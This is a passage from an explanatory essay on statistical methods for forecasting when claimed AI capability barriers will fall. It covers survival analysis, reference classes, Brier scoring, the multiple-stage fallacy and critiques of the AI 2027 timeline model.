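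The 80% range for the true rate is now 40% to 83%, or 43 points wide instead of 27. The correction can also raise the estimate. If the 12 falls had come from eight separate inventions, and one more invention would bring down all four remaining barriers, the estimate would be 9/11, or 82%.

Grouping takes judgement. Someone might argue that larger language models and the later training that taught them to follow instructions were separate developments. Counting them separately gives five arrivals out of seven and an estimate of 67%. A forecaster can try several reasonable groupings and see how much the estimate changes.

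### Barriers still standing

A record usually includes recently named barriers. One that has stood for two years might fall in its third, so it would be wrong to count it as having lasted five years. Leaving it out would also be wrong, because that would ignore the two years it has survived.

Medical researchers have the same problem when patients move away or are still alive at the end of a study. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the usual solution in 1958, and D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues (2021), in *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data*, explain it step by step. For each year, the method takes the cases still under observation and calculates the share that survived the year. Multiplying these shares gives the chance of surviving the whole period:

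chance of still standing = product of (1 − falls / barriers under observation)

A second invented record has ten barriers. Five fell, in years 1, 2, 2, 3 and 5. The other five still held when last checked, in years 2, 4, 4, 6 and 6. A barrier last checked in year 2 counts as under observation for that year and is left out of the table for later years.

| Year | Under observation | Falls | Share surviving the year | Chance of still standing |
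|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 7/9 | 70% |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 58% |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5/5 | 58% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 39% |

The estimated chance of falling within five years is therefore 61%. Counting all ten barriers gives five out of ten, or 50%, which is too low because it treats the three barriers last checked at years 2 and 4 as having survived to year 5. Dropping those three gives five out of seven, or 71%, which is too high because it leaves out the years they survived.

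The table also shows that a barrier that has already stood for three years has a 39/58, or about two in three, chance of standing for two more. Its chance of falling by year 5 is therefore 33%. The 61% figure for a new barrier would be too high because it includes the chance of falling in the first three years.

The 61% is a rough number. The standard error comes from Greenwood's formula, which D'Arrigo and colleagues also give:

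variance = (chance of still standing)² × sum of falls / (observed × (observed − falls))

For these ten barriers the sum is 1/90 + 2/63 + 1/30 + 1/6, or 0.243, and the standard error is 19 percentage points. More than two-thirds of the sum comes from year 5, when one of three barriers fell, raising the estimate from 42% to 61%. A guide for cancer researchers, *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies*, suggests cutting off the curve once fewer than five cases remain. By that rule, this record supports an estimate of 42% within four years but no estimate for longer periods.

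The method also has three assumptions, which D'Arrigo and colleagues list, and records of AI barriers strain all of them:

- Cases that leave the record must have the same prospects as those that stay. If researchers stop running a test because AI has nearly solved it, the barriers that leave were about to fall, and the estimate is too low. If they stop because the test looks hopeless, it is too high.
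- Early and late cases must face the same chances. *Survival Analysis Part I* warns that a change in treatment during a long study can produce spurious results. Investment in AI has grown enormously, so a barrier from 1970 says little about how fast one from 2026 will fall.
- The dates must be known. For the bet on image generators, judges placed the fall anywhere from three months to three years after the start.

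A forecaster with enough cases can calculate a separate curve for each decade. With ten cases, it is better to leave out the old ones and accept the larger error.

### Which past cases to count

The reference class is the set of cases a forecaster counts. For a claim that AI cannot follow the plot of an unfamiliar television drama, the class could be earlier claims about the same type of skill, by the same forecaster, or based on the same method, such as extrapolating a flat trend.

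In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) found that his AI forecasts were most accurate where he could extrapolate numbers or knew the field well, and worse where he had relied on a few optimistic experts or a sense that a topic was "hot". This suggests that a barrier claim based on measured scores belongs in a different class from one based on conversations, even if the same person makes both.

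The cases in a narrower reference class are more relevant, but there are fewer of them. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018. In an analysis of the first 59, it gave half credit for partly correct predictions and scored 59% overall, 75% on industry and 38% on geopolitics. But only ten of those predictions were about industry and four about geopolitics, and only one of the four geopolitical predictions fully came true. Even if geopolitical predictions were no harder than the rest, there would be about a 27% chance of at most one in four fully coming true.

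Partial pooling is a compromise between the small class and the large one. The forecaster adds some imaginary cases to the small class, and gives them the success rate of the large class:

pooled rate = (successes in small class + m × rate in large class) / (cases in small class + m)

The number m sets how much weight the large class gets. With m = 6, the geopolitics score becomes (1.5 + 6 × 0.59) / 10, or 50%, and the industry score becomes (7.5 + 6 × 0.59) / 16, or 69%. The gap between them shrinks from 37 points to 19, and the score for the smaller class moves further. Laplace's formula is the same calculation with m = 2 and a rate of 50%.

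Suppose only one of four hypothetical barriers to reliability fell within five years, while the rate in the broader record is 63%. With m = 6, the estimate for a new reliability barrier is (1 + 6 × 0.63) / 10, or about 48%. If ten of 40 had fallen instead, the larger sample would carry more weight, and the estimate would be 30%.

The value of m should be larger when success rates differ less between classes. When there are many classes, statisticians estimate m from the data. A forecaster with only three or four has to choose m, and should do so before calculating the probability, because someone who can freely choose both the class and the weight can get almost any number.

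### How barriers enter the record

The list of past barriers is seldom a fair sample, though all these corrections assume it is. People tend to name skills that AI nearly has, because those failures are conspicuous, rather than skills far out of its reach. Readers remember a confident "never" that lasted six months, while a barrier that still holds makes no news. A claim is also settled as soon as AI passes, but if AI keeps failing, a vague claim may never be scored.

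If a fall is more likely than a hold to enter the record, the forecaster can correct the odds:

true odds of a fall = recorded odds / (chance of recording a fall / chance of recording a hold)

The first invented record has 12 falls and four holds, which gives odds of 3 to 1 that a barrier falls. If people record falls twice as readily as holds, the true odds are 1.5 to 1, a fall rate of 60%. If they record falls three times as readily, the fall rate is 50%. Nobody knows how much more readily people record falls, but trying a few values shows how much of a high fall rate could be due to selective memory alone. Collections of failed optimistic forecasts over-represent holds, so their fall rates need to be corrected upward.

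A better remedy is to choose the cases without looking at the outcomes. For a review of famous futurists, the programmer Dan Luu took the names from a list on Wikipedia. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), Luu reviewed the forecasts of one widely cited AI sceptic. A Reddit user had already posted a list of Zitron's failures but could have picked the worst ones, so Luu asked ChatGPT to list predictions without favouring right or wrong ones, read the posts it linked to, and discarded any predictions that couldn't be tested.

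Luu also left out predictions that were almost bound to come true. The Reddit list counted one of these as a failed prediction that OpenAI would collapse within one or two years. Zitron had actually written that the company would either collapse or raise much more money, and it raised the money. Since OpenAI itself expected to lose money, Luu thought the prediction contained very little information and didn't count it for or against Zitron.

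A forecaster's measured accuracy also depends on who does the scoring. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil often cite an accuracy of 86%, but Luu scored the same predictions and got 7%. The State of AI Report grades its own predictions and publishes its reasons. Of the ten predictions it made in 2025, it marked two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. Its accuracy that year was 20%, 45% or 70%, depending on whether a partly correct prediction gets no credit, half credit or full credit.

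### "Past barriers fell, so this one will"

Even a fair sample with a high fall rate is weaker support for this argument than it seems. Scott Alexander's essay "Heuristics That Almost Always Work" describes a security guard at a shop that is almost never robbed. Every noise he hears turns out to be the wind, so he stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time, but a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it could replace him, because the shop employs him for the 0.1% of cases when there is a robber.

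Both sides of the argument about AI can use such a rule. One of Alexander's characters dismisses every predicted upheaval and ends up with the best forecasting record. Someone who answers every barrier claim with "that will fall too" is using the reverse rule. In the first invented record, that reverse rule would have been right in 12 of 16 cases and wrong in the four where a warning of delay would have been useful.

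Alexander adds that such rules create false agreement. Suppose a rule gives 99.9% confidence, and several experts who privately rely on it all announce the same conclusion. A listener who thinks they reached it independently might raise their confidence to 99.999%, even though the experts have added no new evidence. If five commentators say that a barrier will fall because barriers always fall, the forecaster has heard only one argument, and the count already includes it.

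A long record of fallen barriers is compatible with a permanent stop at the next one, because developers reach a lasting limit only after overcoming every barrier before it.

The order in which barriers fall affects how much past successes should raise confidence that the next one will fall. Suppose a milestone requires ten skills, and a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that one of them is a lasting limit. Nine barriers have since fallen. If the limit was equally likely to be any of the ten, it had only a one in ten chance of being the last one left. The odds of a limit therefore go from 1:1 to 1:10, or about 9%, and the last barrier has a 91% chance of being removable. Laplace's formula gives the same figure, 10/11, for nine falls in nine cases.

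But if developers always remove the easiest remaining barrier, a lasting limit would certainly be the last of the ten, and the other nine would have fallen whether or not it existed. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the chance that the last barrier is a lasting limit stays at 50%.

AI lies somewhere between these cases. Developers pick easier problems first, but they also work on many at once, and the order can surprise people, as it did when AI solved Millennium problems before a robot wired a house. Barriers may still fall in order of difficulty for AI rather than at random. People judge that difficulty badly, so an ordinary-looking skill could then be the hardest one left. The past fall rate is most useful for a barrier that resembles several fallen ones, and least useful for one that has survived while the barriers around it fell.

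### When a critic keeps being wrong

A critic who has predicted several barriers that fell may still be right about the next one. Alexander gives a similar case in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. A doctor warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug might be unsafe. The patient takes it and is fine, then ignores the same warning at 250 mg and 500 mg, and dies at 1,000 mg. The doctor had claimed only that some dose would kill and that nobody knew which.

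How much the record should count against a critic depends on the probability the critic gave. Alexander compares a theory that each new escalation in a war has a 2% chance of causing a disaster with a theory that the chance is zero. Someone who starts at even odds and sees three escalations without a disaster should lower the probability of the first theory from 50% to 48.5%. If that theory had put the chance at 90% each time, the same three outcomes would have reduced its probability to about 0.1%.

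For barrier claims, let p be the critic's stated chance that a barrier holds, and q the chance that the forecaster would give without the critic. Each time a barrier falls:

new odds that the critic's figures are right = old odds × (1 − p) / (1 − q)

Here q is 40%, close to the 39% from the table of ten barriers. If a critic gives a barrier a 95% chance of holding and is wrong, the ratio is 0.05/0.60, or 1/12, and trust in that critic drops from 50% to 8%. A correct prediction gives a ratio of 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, so this critic needs about three successes to make up for one failure. Trust in a critic who says 50% drops much less, from 50% to 37% after three barriers fall. These figures assume that the barriers fall for separate reasons. If one new kind of model removed all three, the critic made something closer to one mistake than three.

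Zitron's predictions are an extreme case because of how certain he sounded. In November 2024 he called Meta a dying company and said Google and Microsoft were forcing AI into their products because they no longer knew how to grow. All three increased their revenue by at least 15% in 2025. He also called Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot so unrealistic that the chief executive should be fired for it, and Gemini reached 750 million. Luu, who records a probability with each serious prediction, says that even one error at that level of confidence would indicate great overconfidence. Zitron gave no numbers, so readers have to infer p from his tone. If he was exaggerating for effect, as a defender could argue, readers cannot treat his certainty as evidence.

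Luu also examined the reasoning behind the predictions, because a prediction's outcome doesn't always show whether the argument for it was sound. One of Zitron's arguments did concern a capability barrier. In 2024 he argued that AI performance could not rise further because its rate of false statements was as low as it would ever get. Luu had noted that year that a program could already improve a model's code by running it, returning the errors and repeating until the tests passed. Zitron's argument overlooked this way around the barrier, so later predictions that rely on the same argument deserve less trust too. Other errors were simpler. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found that a spreadsheet behind one of Zitron's estimates of Anthropic's revenue omitted some days, counted others twice and treated two months as one.

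Sound reasoning can also count in a forecaster's favour. Luu rated the programmer Steve Yegge above his raw score because Yegge's predictions were well argued and mostly pointed in the right direction, even when the details were wrong.

Luu found that after November 2025 most of Zitron's predictions either could not be tested or had not yet come due. Zitron had written that attaching dates to predictions was not very useful. *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* adds that when a Vanity Fair interviewer asked about his errors, he replied that he had learned a lot since 2024. He may have, but we can't check without dated predictions, so our trust in him should still be based on his earlier record.

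Distrusting a critic is no reason to believe the opposite of what they predict. Alexander gives the example of a pundit who keeps announcing that an elderly leader is about to die. Once the pundit has been wrong often enough, a listener should go back to the ordinary death rate for someone of that age, which is well above zero. Similarly, a forecaster judging a barrier should start from the fall rate in the record and adjust it for what is known about that barrier. If the rate is 61% over five years, the next barrier a discredited critic names still has a 39% chance of holding for that long.

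### Scoring barrier forecasts

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how good a set of probabilities was. Each outcome counts as 1 if the barrier fell by the stated date and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (stated probability of a fall − outcome)²

A Brier score of zero is perfect, and saying 50% every time gives 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes a barrier has a 70% chance of falling expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21, for saying 70%, and 0.30 for saying 100%.

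A good score requires both calibration and discrimination. Forecasts are calibrated if barriers given a 70% chance of falling do fall about 70% of the time. They discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to the barriers that fall than to those that hold. Suppose three forecasters rated the same 20 invented barriers, ten that looked easy and ten that looked hard. Twelve fell, nine from the easy-looking group and three from the hard-looking group.

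| Forecaster | Easy-looking barriers (9 of 10 fell) | Hard-looking barriers (3 of 10 fell) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| B | 90% | 30% | 0.15 |
| C | 100% | 0% | 0.20 |

Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the barriers fell, but could be replaced by Alexander's rock. Forecasters B and C sorted the barriers equally well, but C was overconfident. The score separates the two qualities:

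Brier score = variance of outcomes − discrimination + calibration error

The variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, for all three. Discrimination is the average squared distance between each group's fall rate and the overall rate. For B and C it is 0.3², or 0.09, because the groups' rates of 90% and 30% are each 30 points from the overall 60%. Calibration error is the average squared distance between the stated and actual rates. For C it is (0.1² + 0.3²) / 2, or 0.05, so C's score is 0.24 − 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.20.

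Real AI forecasts have done less well than B. Levermore gave the researchers' 2016 forecasts a score of 0.21. They expected about nine of the 32 milestones to be reached by early 2023, and ten were, so their overall pace was nearly right. Multiplying every waiting time by 1.5 worsened the score to about 0.27, and dividing by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. Assigning 31% to every milestone would have scored 0.215, almost as well, though nobody could have known in 2016 that 31% was the right constant. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the milestones, the score rose to 0.31, so the researchers knew something about which would come first. Levermore rounded most probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90%, which makes small differences unreliable. Brundage scored 0.22 on his own forecasts and called that slightly better than chance.

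Brier scores are comparable only for the same set of claims, because easy claims lower the average error. If B added 80 predictions that were certain to come true and gave each 99.9%, B's score would fall from 0.15 to 0.03 with no gain in skill. Luu makes this point about near-certain predictions like the one about OpenAI, which would improve a record without making its bolder claims any more credible.

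The Brier score also barely distinguishes high confidence from extreme confidence when a forecast is wrong. A forecaster who gives 99% to something that doesn't happen scores 0.98, and one who gives 99.9999% scores 1.00, though the second gave the actual outcome only a ten-thousandth of the probability the first did. Under the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, they score 4.6 and 13.8. This score suits claims that something will "never" happen, but a single error can outweigh the rest of a long record.

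Barrier claims also need a fixed scoring date, because they can be settled early only if the barrier falls. Suppose a sceptic publishes ten claims at the end of 2026, each giving a 30% chance that a barrier will fall by the end of 2031, and two have fallen by the end of 2028. Scoring only those two claims would give the sceptic a Brier score of 0.49, because both falls were rated unlikely. If the other eight barriers hold through 2031, the score across all ten claims will be 0.17.

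## Putting barriers into a timeline forecast

To turn a belief about a barrier into a timeline, a forecaster needs three more estimates: how long the barrier would hold if it were a lasting limit, how long it would hold if it were a removable obstacle, and how much work would remain after it fell.

### One barrier

Suppose a forecaster starts with the record of past barriers, adjusts for what is known about a new one, and gives a 40% chance that it is a lasting limit and a 60% chance that it is a removable obstacle. The forecaster gives a lasting limit, which would take a new idea to overcome, a 5% chance of falling in any year, and a removable obstacle a 25% chance. Once the barrier falls, developers would need four more years to turn the new skill into the end milestone, such as AI that can do any remote job.

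When the yearly chance stays the same, the average wait is 1 divided by that chance, just as a four-sided die takes four rolls on average to show a one. The average wait is therefore 20 years for a lasting limit and 4 years for a removable obstacle. The average time to the milestone is:

0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 4 + 4 = 14.4 years

The timeline is the full distribution behind that average. The chance that the barrier still stands after *n* years is:

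0.4 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.6 × 0.75ⁿ

The chance that the milestone has arrived four years after that is 1 minus this figure.

| Years from now | Milestone reached, if a lasting limit | Milestone reached, if a removable obstacle | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 5% | 25% | 17% |
| 9 | 23% | 76% | 55% |
| 14 | 40% | 94% | 73% |
| 24 | 64% | Over 99% | 85% |
| 34 | 79% | Over 99% | 91% |

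The median is nine years, because the overall chance first passes 50% in the ninth year. The mean is more than five years later because a few very long waits pull it up. The length of those waits doesn't affect the median.

This makes the median a poor guide to how much a lasting limit matters. If the forecaster halves the yearly chance that a lasting limit falls, to 2.5%, the mean rises from 14.4 to 22.4 years but the median stays at nine. If a lasting limit never falls, the mean is infinite but the median is still only 11 years. The date by which the milestone has a 90% chance of arriving is more sensitive, moving from 32 years away in the original example to 59 with the 2.5% figure. Two forecasters who disagree strongly about a barrier can therefore give the same median, and a reader needs a later date, such as the 90% one, to see the disagreement.

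The four-year estimate for further work also needs checking, because some of that work may not have to wait for the barrier to fall. Before anyone solves long-term memory, companies could build the software that connects an AI worker to an employer's systems, but they could not test whether the worker keeps learning over a year on the job. If all four years of work could be done before the barrier fell, the median would drop from nine years to five and the mean to 11.3.

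### Several barriers

A milestone that needs several skills arrives only after the last barrier to those skills has fallen. If any one of several routes would reach the milestone, its date depends on the fastest. For example, context windows large enough to hold months of work might make continual learning unnecessary.

If two independent barriers each have a 25% chance of falling in any year, the chance that at least one falls in a given year is 1 − 0.75², or 43.75%. The first fall therefore takes 1 / 0.4375 years on average, or about 2.3. Each barrier takes four years to fall on average, so the two waits add up to an average of eight years. Subtracting the shorter wait leaves an average of about 5.7 years until both have fallen.

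| Barriers | Any one is enough | All must fall, with work on all at once | All must fall, with work on one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| 2 | 2.3 years | 5.7 years | 8 years |
| 5 | 1.3 years | 8.4 years | 20 years |

The same five barriers can thus mean a wait of one year or twenty, so a forecaster who lists five missing skills tells readers little about the date without explaining how those skills relate to each other.

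Correlation brings the wait for the first barrier to fall closer to the wait for the last. If one invention would remove both barriers, the average wait is four years whether the milestone needs one or both to fall. Partial correlation has a smaller effect. If two barriers like the one in the running example each have a 55% chance of falling within five years, and they are independent, the chance that both fall is 0.55², or 30%. If they are either both lasting limits or both removable obstacles, that chance rises to 37%, and the chance that at least one falls drops from 80% to 73%. Treating related barriers as independent therefore makes a milestone look too distant if it needs all of them to fall, and too close if it needs any one of them to fall.

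### Multiplying a chain of conditions

Some forecasters choose a date and multiply the probabilities of everything that must happen by then. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for a contest run by Open Philanthropy. Their milestone was AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They multiplied ten probabilities, each conditional on the earlier events happening.

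| Condition, by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and make them in large numbers | 60% |
| Industry massively expands the supply of chips and electricity | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
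| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The first five factors multiply to about 1.1% and the last five to 38%, so the result is 0.4%.

Cost is the lowest factor. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that human-level AGI would have cost about $1 million an hour to run on 2023 hardware, 40,000 times their limit. Learning speed is the next lowest. In the forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Sanders explained that a program can play millions of games of Go against itself overnight, but a self-driving car has to learn partly on real roads, where feedback is slow and expensive.

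### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the typical failure of such chains the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination for president. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, and so about a 2% chance overall, but Trump won the nomination. The blogger Jeff Kaufman quotes Yudkowsky's argument and responds to it in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016).

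Yudkowsky sees three problems with these chains. First, forecasters underestimate how much they would learn from the early stages succeeding. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first appeared. If Silver had raised his probabilities from 50% for the first stage to 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95% for the later ones, the product would have been 14%. Second, forecasters treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. Third, because people prefer moderate probabilities, anyone can make an event look unlikely by adding stages. Ten stages at 80% each give 11%, and twenty give 1%.

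Kaufman had used a chain of probabilities to estimate the chance that doctors will revive people frozen after death, and Yudkowsky had called it an egregious example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he saw only one realistic route to revival. He agreed that people struggle to fully imagine a world where several surprising things have already happened. But he thought that working through the steps helps against over-optimism, and that two failures were too few to condemn the method. Businesses routinely use such chains to estimate how many visitors to a website will buy something, with fairly good results.

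Kaufman's case for chains is strongest when each step is necessary and the forecaster has data on it. A company can count how many visitors leave its website at each page, but forecasters have no comparable data from many separate attempts to build AGI.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected this objection and devoted part of their paper to whether their framework was a trick. They also gave transformative AGI a 41% chance by 2100, so their doubts were mostly about the two decades to 2043. In the forum discussion, Sanders pointed out that the ten estimates ran from 16% to 95% and that none were extreme. He thought the low result came from being uncertain about many things at once.

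A critic named Paul replied that the conditions were not all necessary, because strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. If five independent quantities each have an even chance of being above average, the chance that all five are is 1/32, or 3%, but the chance that their total is above average is 50%. Similarly, AI with better algorithms needs fewer chips, and more capable AI can work with less capable robots. Sanders answered that the factors were conditional probabilities. Using conditional probabilities accounts for correlation, but it doesn't answer Paul's objection, because the five quantities in the example are independent and their conditional probabilities are also 50%. Sanders had a better answer for chips, since he and Allyn-Feuer had averaged over a wide range of possible computing needs.

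The five derailment factors are easier to defend as necessary conditions, since they cover only events serious enough to delay the milestone beyond 2043. But as another reader noted, the chain has no factors for events that would speed up progress. A war, for example, might lead governments to spend much more on AI. If there were a 5% chance that the milestone would be reached by 2043 only because of such an event, the total would be 5.4%, more than thirteen times the published figure.

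*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* argues that listing alternative routes can lead to an error in the opposite direction. Someone who names ten ways for AI to reach a milestone, and gives each a 10% chance, gets a 65% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.9¹⁰) if the routes are independent. If all ten depend on the same missing idea, the chance could be as low as 10%.

### How the 2043 chain looks in 2026

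None of the ten factors is settled, because each concerns the whole period to 2043. But for two of them, the reasoning about work done on computers is less convincing now than when it was written.

Reinforcement learning now lets models learn faster by practising on many problems in parallel, at least where a program can check the answers. The 40% figure is more reasonable for physical and social skills, where AI still has to wait for real-world feedback.

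The cost estimate looks worse. Using METR's data, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated that AI systems were already perhaps five to ten times cheaper than people on average across a set of software tasks. This makes $1 million an hour a poor guide to the price of the skills AI has acquired since. It does not refute an estimate for full AGI, because those systems could not do everything a person can.

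The 60% for algorithms also looks low to anyone who thinks present methods need only small additions, but long-term memory is still unsolved, which leaves room for doubt. Robotics has changed the forecast least. War, pandemic, depression and regulation have not stopped AI so far. If the risk is spread evenly over the period, three years without such a disruption raise the combined probability of the last five factors from 38% to about 44%.

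Suppose a forecaster now gives 90% for algorithms, 80% for learning speed and 70% for cost, and leaves robots and chips as they were:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.46 × 0.44 = 6%

This is about fifteen times the original result but still low. Anyone who finds it too low has to dispute the remaining factors or the decision to multiply them. The probability also depends on how the milestone is defined. Sanders said that he and Allyn-Feuer would have given higher probabilities for a looser milestone, such as AI as intelligent as people, and a forecast for remote work could leave out the robots.

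### Adding up the gaps after a benchmark

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo's group published in April 2025, used a model that adds waiting times instead of multiplying probabilities. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 copies of the AI for every human research engineer.

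Lifland and Jurkovic's benchmarks-and-gaps model starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks. People given eight hours had a median score of 0.66, and the best AI in early 2025 scored about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic considered the benchmark saturated at 1.5, roughly the level of the best human. A logistic curve fitted to past scores reached that level in 2026. They then listed what an AI with that score might still be unable to do, and estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 pace it would take to close each gap. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied its own estimates.

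| Gap: what AI must still learn to do | Lifland (median months) | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon: finish coding tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity: work in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback: work from a vague description, with no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects: handle several codebases that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
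| Specialisation: do the exact projects that AI companies pursue | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed: become fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps, not yet identified | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Adding the waits makes sense here because Lifland and Jurkovic defined each step as everything in the previous step plus one more difficulty. They also allowed for overlap, giving parallel projects little more than a month because an AI that can handle huge codebases and month-long tasks has already learned most of what those projects require.

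The sums in the last row are only a rough guide to the model's output, because each estimate has a long upper tail. Lifland's 80% interval for cost and speed runs from 1 to 48 months, and a distribution of the shape he used with a median of 6.9 months has a mean of about 22 months. If the seven gaps were independent, at least one would probably take far longer than its median, so the median total would be higher than the sum of the medians. In the model, the gaps are positively correlated, which brings the median total closer to the sum of the medians but makes very long totals more likely, because the gaps tend to be slow together.

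The model then converts months of progress into calendar time by assuming that AI will increasingly speed up AI research. A coding error exaggerated this speedup. In one example, at the halfway point to the superhuman coder, progress should have been 1.87 times the normal pace, but the program calculated 3.06. Lifland and Jurkovic reported in December 2025 that the error had moved the model's median by about nine months.

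As first published, the model gave median dates of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* explains that FutureSearch roughly agreed with the others about when AI would saturate the benchmark. Nearly all the disagreement was therefore about the gaps, especially working without feedback and difficulties nobody had named.

### titotal's critique and the reply

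In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous writer titotal (2025) examined the method and code and objected that very little of the model had been tested against data. Lifland had set the date for saturating RE-Bench partly by judgement instead of using the fitted curve, and the curve's ceiling was also a guess. *The practical value of flawed models* notes that much of the critique concerned the assumption that time horizons might grow faster than exponentially.

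That assumption affects the largest gap in the table below. In a companion model based on time horizons alone, Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third 3.6. This infinite series adds up to 45 months (4.5 / 0.1), so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years. The table starts from a horizon of 15 minutes and uses Lifland's median and 80% interval for the horizon that a superhuman coder needs.

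| Horizon required | Doublings needed | Time at a steady 4.5 months each | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | 9.4 | 42 months | 28 months |
| 10 working years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 working years | 23.2 | 104 months | 41 months |

Requiring the coder to have a horizon of 1,200 years rather than a month delays the forecast date by only 13 months if doubling accelerates, but by much longer if doubling is steady. The choice of curve therefore nearly determines the date, whatever difficulty the forecaster assumes for the milestone.

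Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, accepted several corrections, paid titotal a $500 reward for them, and agreed that RE-Bench perhaps did not belong in the model. He defended the accelerating curve by arguing that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one day to ten. METR's data also showed faster doubling since 2024, though from few models. He said that even without acceleration, his later model gave more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. More broadly, he argued that any model of this subject involves guesswork, and that publishing a flawed one in full at least lets critics see the guesses.

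The reply makes a convincing case for publishing the forecast but a weaker one for its dates. Someone who rejects the accelerating curve can change it and rerun the model, which most timelines don't allow. But the output is close to being the forecasters' own opinions worked through consistently, so its agreement with them is not independent evidence for the model or the opinions. Lifland and Jurkovic later added a notice that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Lifland had meanwhile revised the model, which moved his median to 2030, but titotal thought most of the objections also applied to the new version.

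*Comments on AI 2027* raises a different problem, which better curves would not solve. People are bad at guessing which skills a job requires, so they tend to discover new gaps after AI has closed the ones they listed. One person replied that earlier benchmarks were much further from real work than RE-Bench is, but admitted that experts had once thought the same of chess.

The model includes a row for unidentified gaps, but Lifland gives it 5.5 months, only 13% of his total. Driverless cars took ten years to get from supervised drives to a public service, which suggests a larger allowance. If the unidentified gaps added as much time as all the named ones together, Lifland's total would be 74 months, almost the same as FutureSearch's.

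According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, AI was advancing by 2026 at about 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. That is a good result for the scenario's early years, but it is weak evidence about the gaps, most of which come later.

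## Updating as a barrier holds or falls

In the running example, the barrier is either a lasting limit (40% likely), with a 5% chance of falling each year, or a removable obstacle (60% likely), with a 25% chance. Four years of work follow after it falls. These figures also determine how the forecaster should revise the timeline later, because they give the probability that the barrier will hold or fall in a given year under each hypothesis.

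### The forecast year by year

The chance that the barrier falls in the first year is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 25%, or 17%. Suppose it holds. A lasting limit had a 95% chance of holding and a removable obstacle a 75% chance, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.75, or about 1.27. The odds of a lasting limit go from 2:3 to about 2.53:3, a belief of 46%. Counted in years from the start, the mean arrival of the milestone is now:

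1 + 0.458 × 20 + 0.542 × 4 + 4 = 16.3

The 1 is the year that has passed, 20 and 4 are the average waits in years for the two kinds of barrier, and the last 4 is the years of work left after the barrier falls. Repeating the calculation for two more years in which the barrier holds gives this table.

| Years the barrier has held | Belief in a lasting limit | Chance of a fall in the next year | Mean arrival | Median arrival | Chance of the milestone by year 9 |
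|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 17% | Year 14.4 | Year 9 | 55% |
| 1 | 46% | 15.8% | Year 16.3 | Year 10 | 46% |
| 2 | 52% | 14.7% | Year 18.3 | Year 12 | 35% |
| 3 | 58% | 13.5% | Year 20.2 | Year 13 | 24% |

Each year that the barrier holds delays the mean forecast date by almost two years. About half of the delay is the year that passed, and the other half comes from a stronger belief that the limit is lasting. The table applies if developers tried about as hard as the forecaster expected.

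If the barrier falls in the first year, the milestone arrives in year 5, more than nine years before the original mean. The two possible results of the first year, weighted by their chances, average to the forecast the year began with:

0.17 × 5 + 0.83 × 16.3 = 14.4

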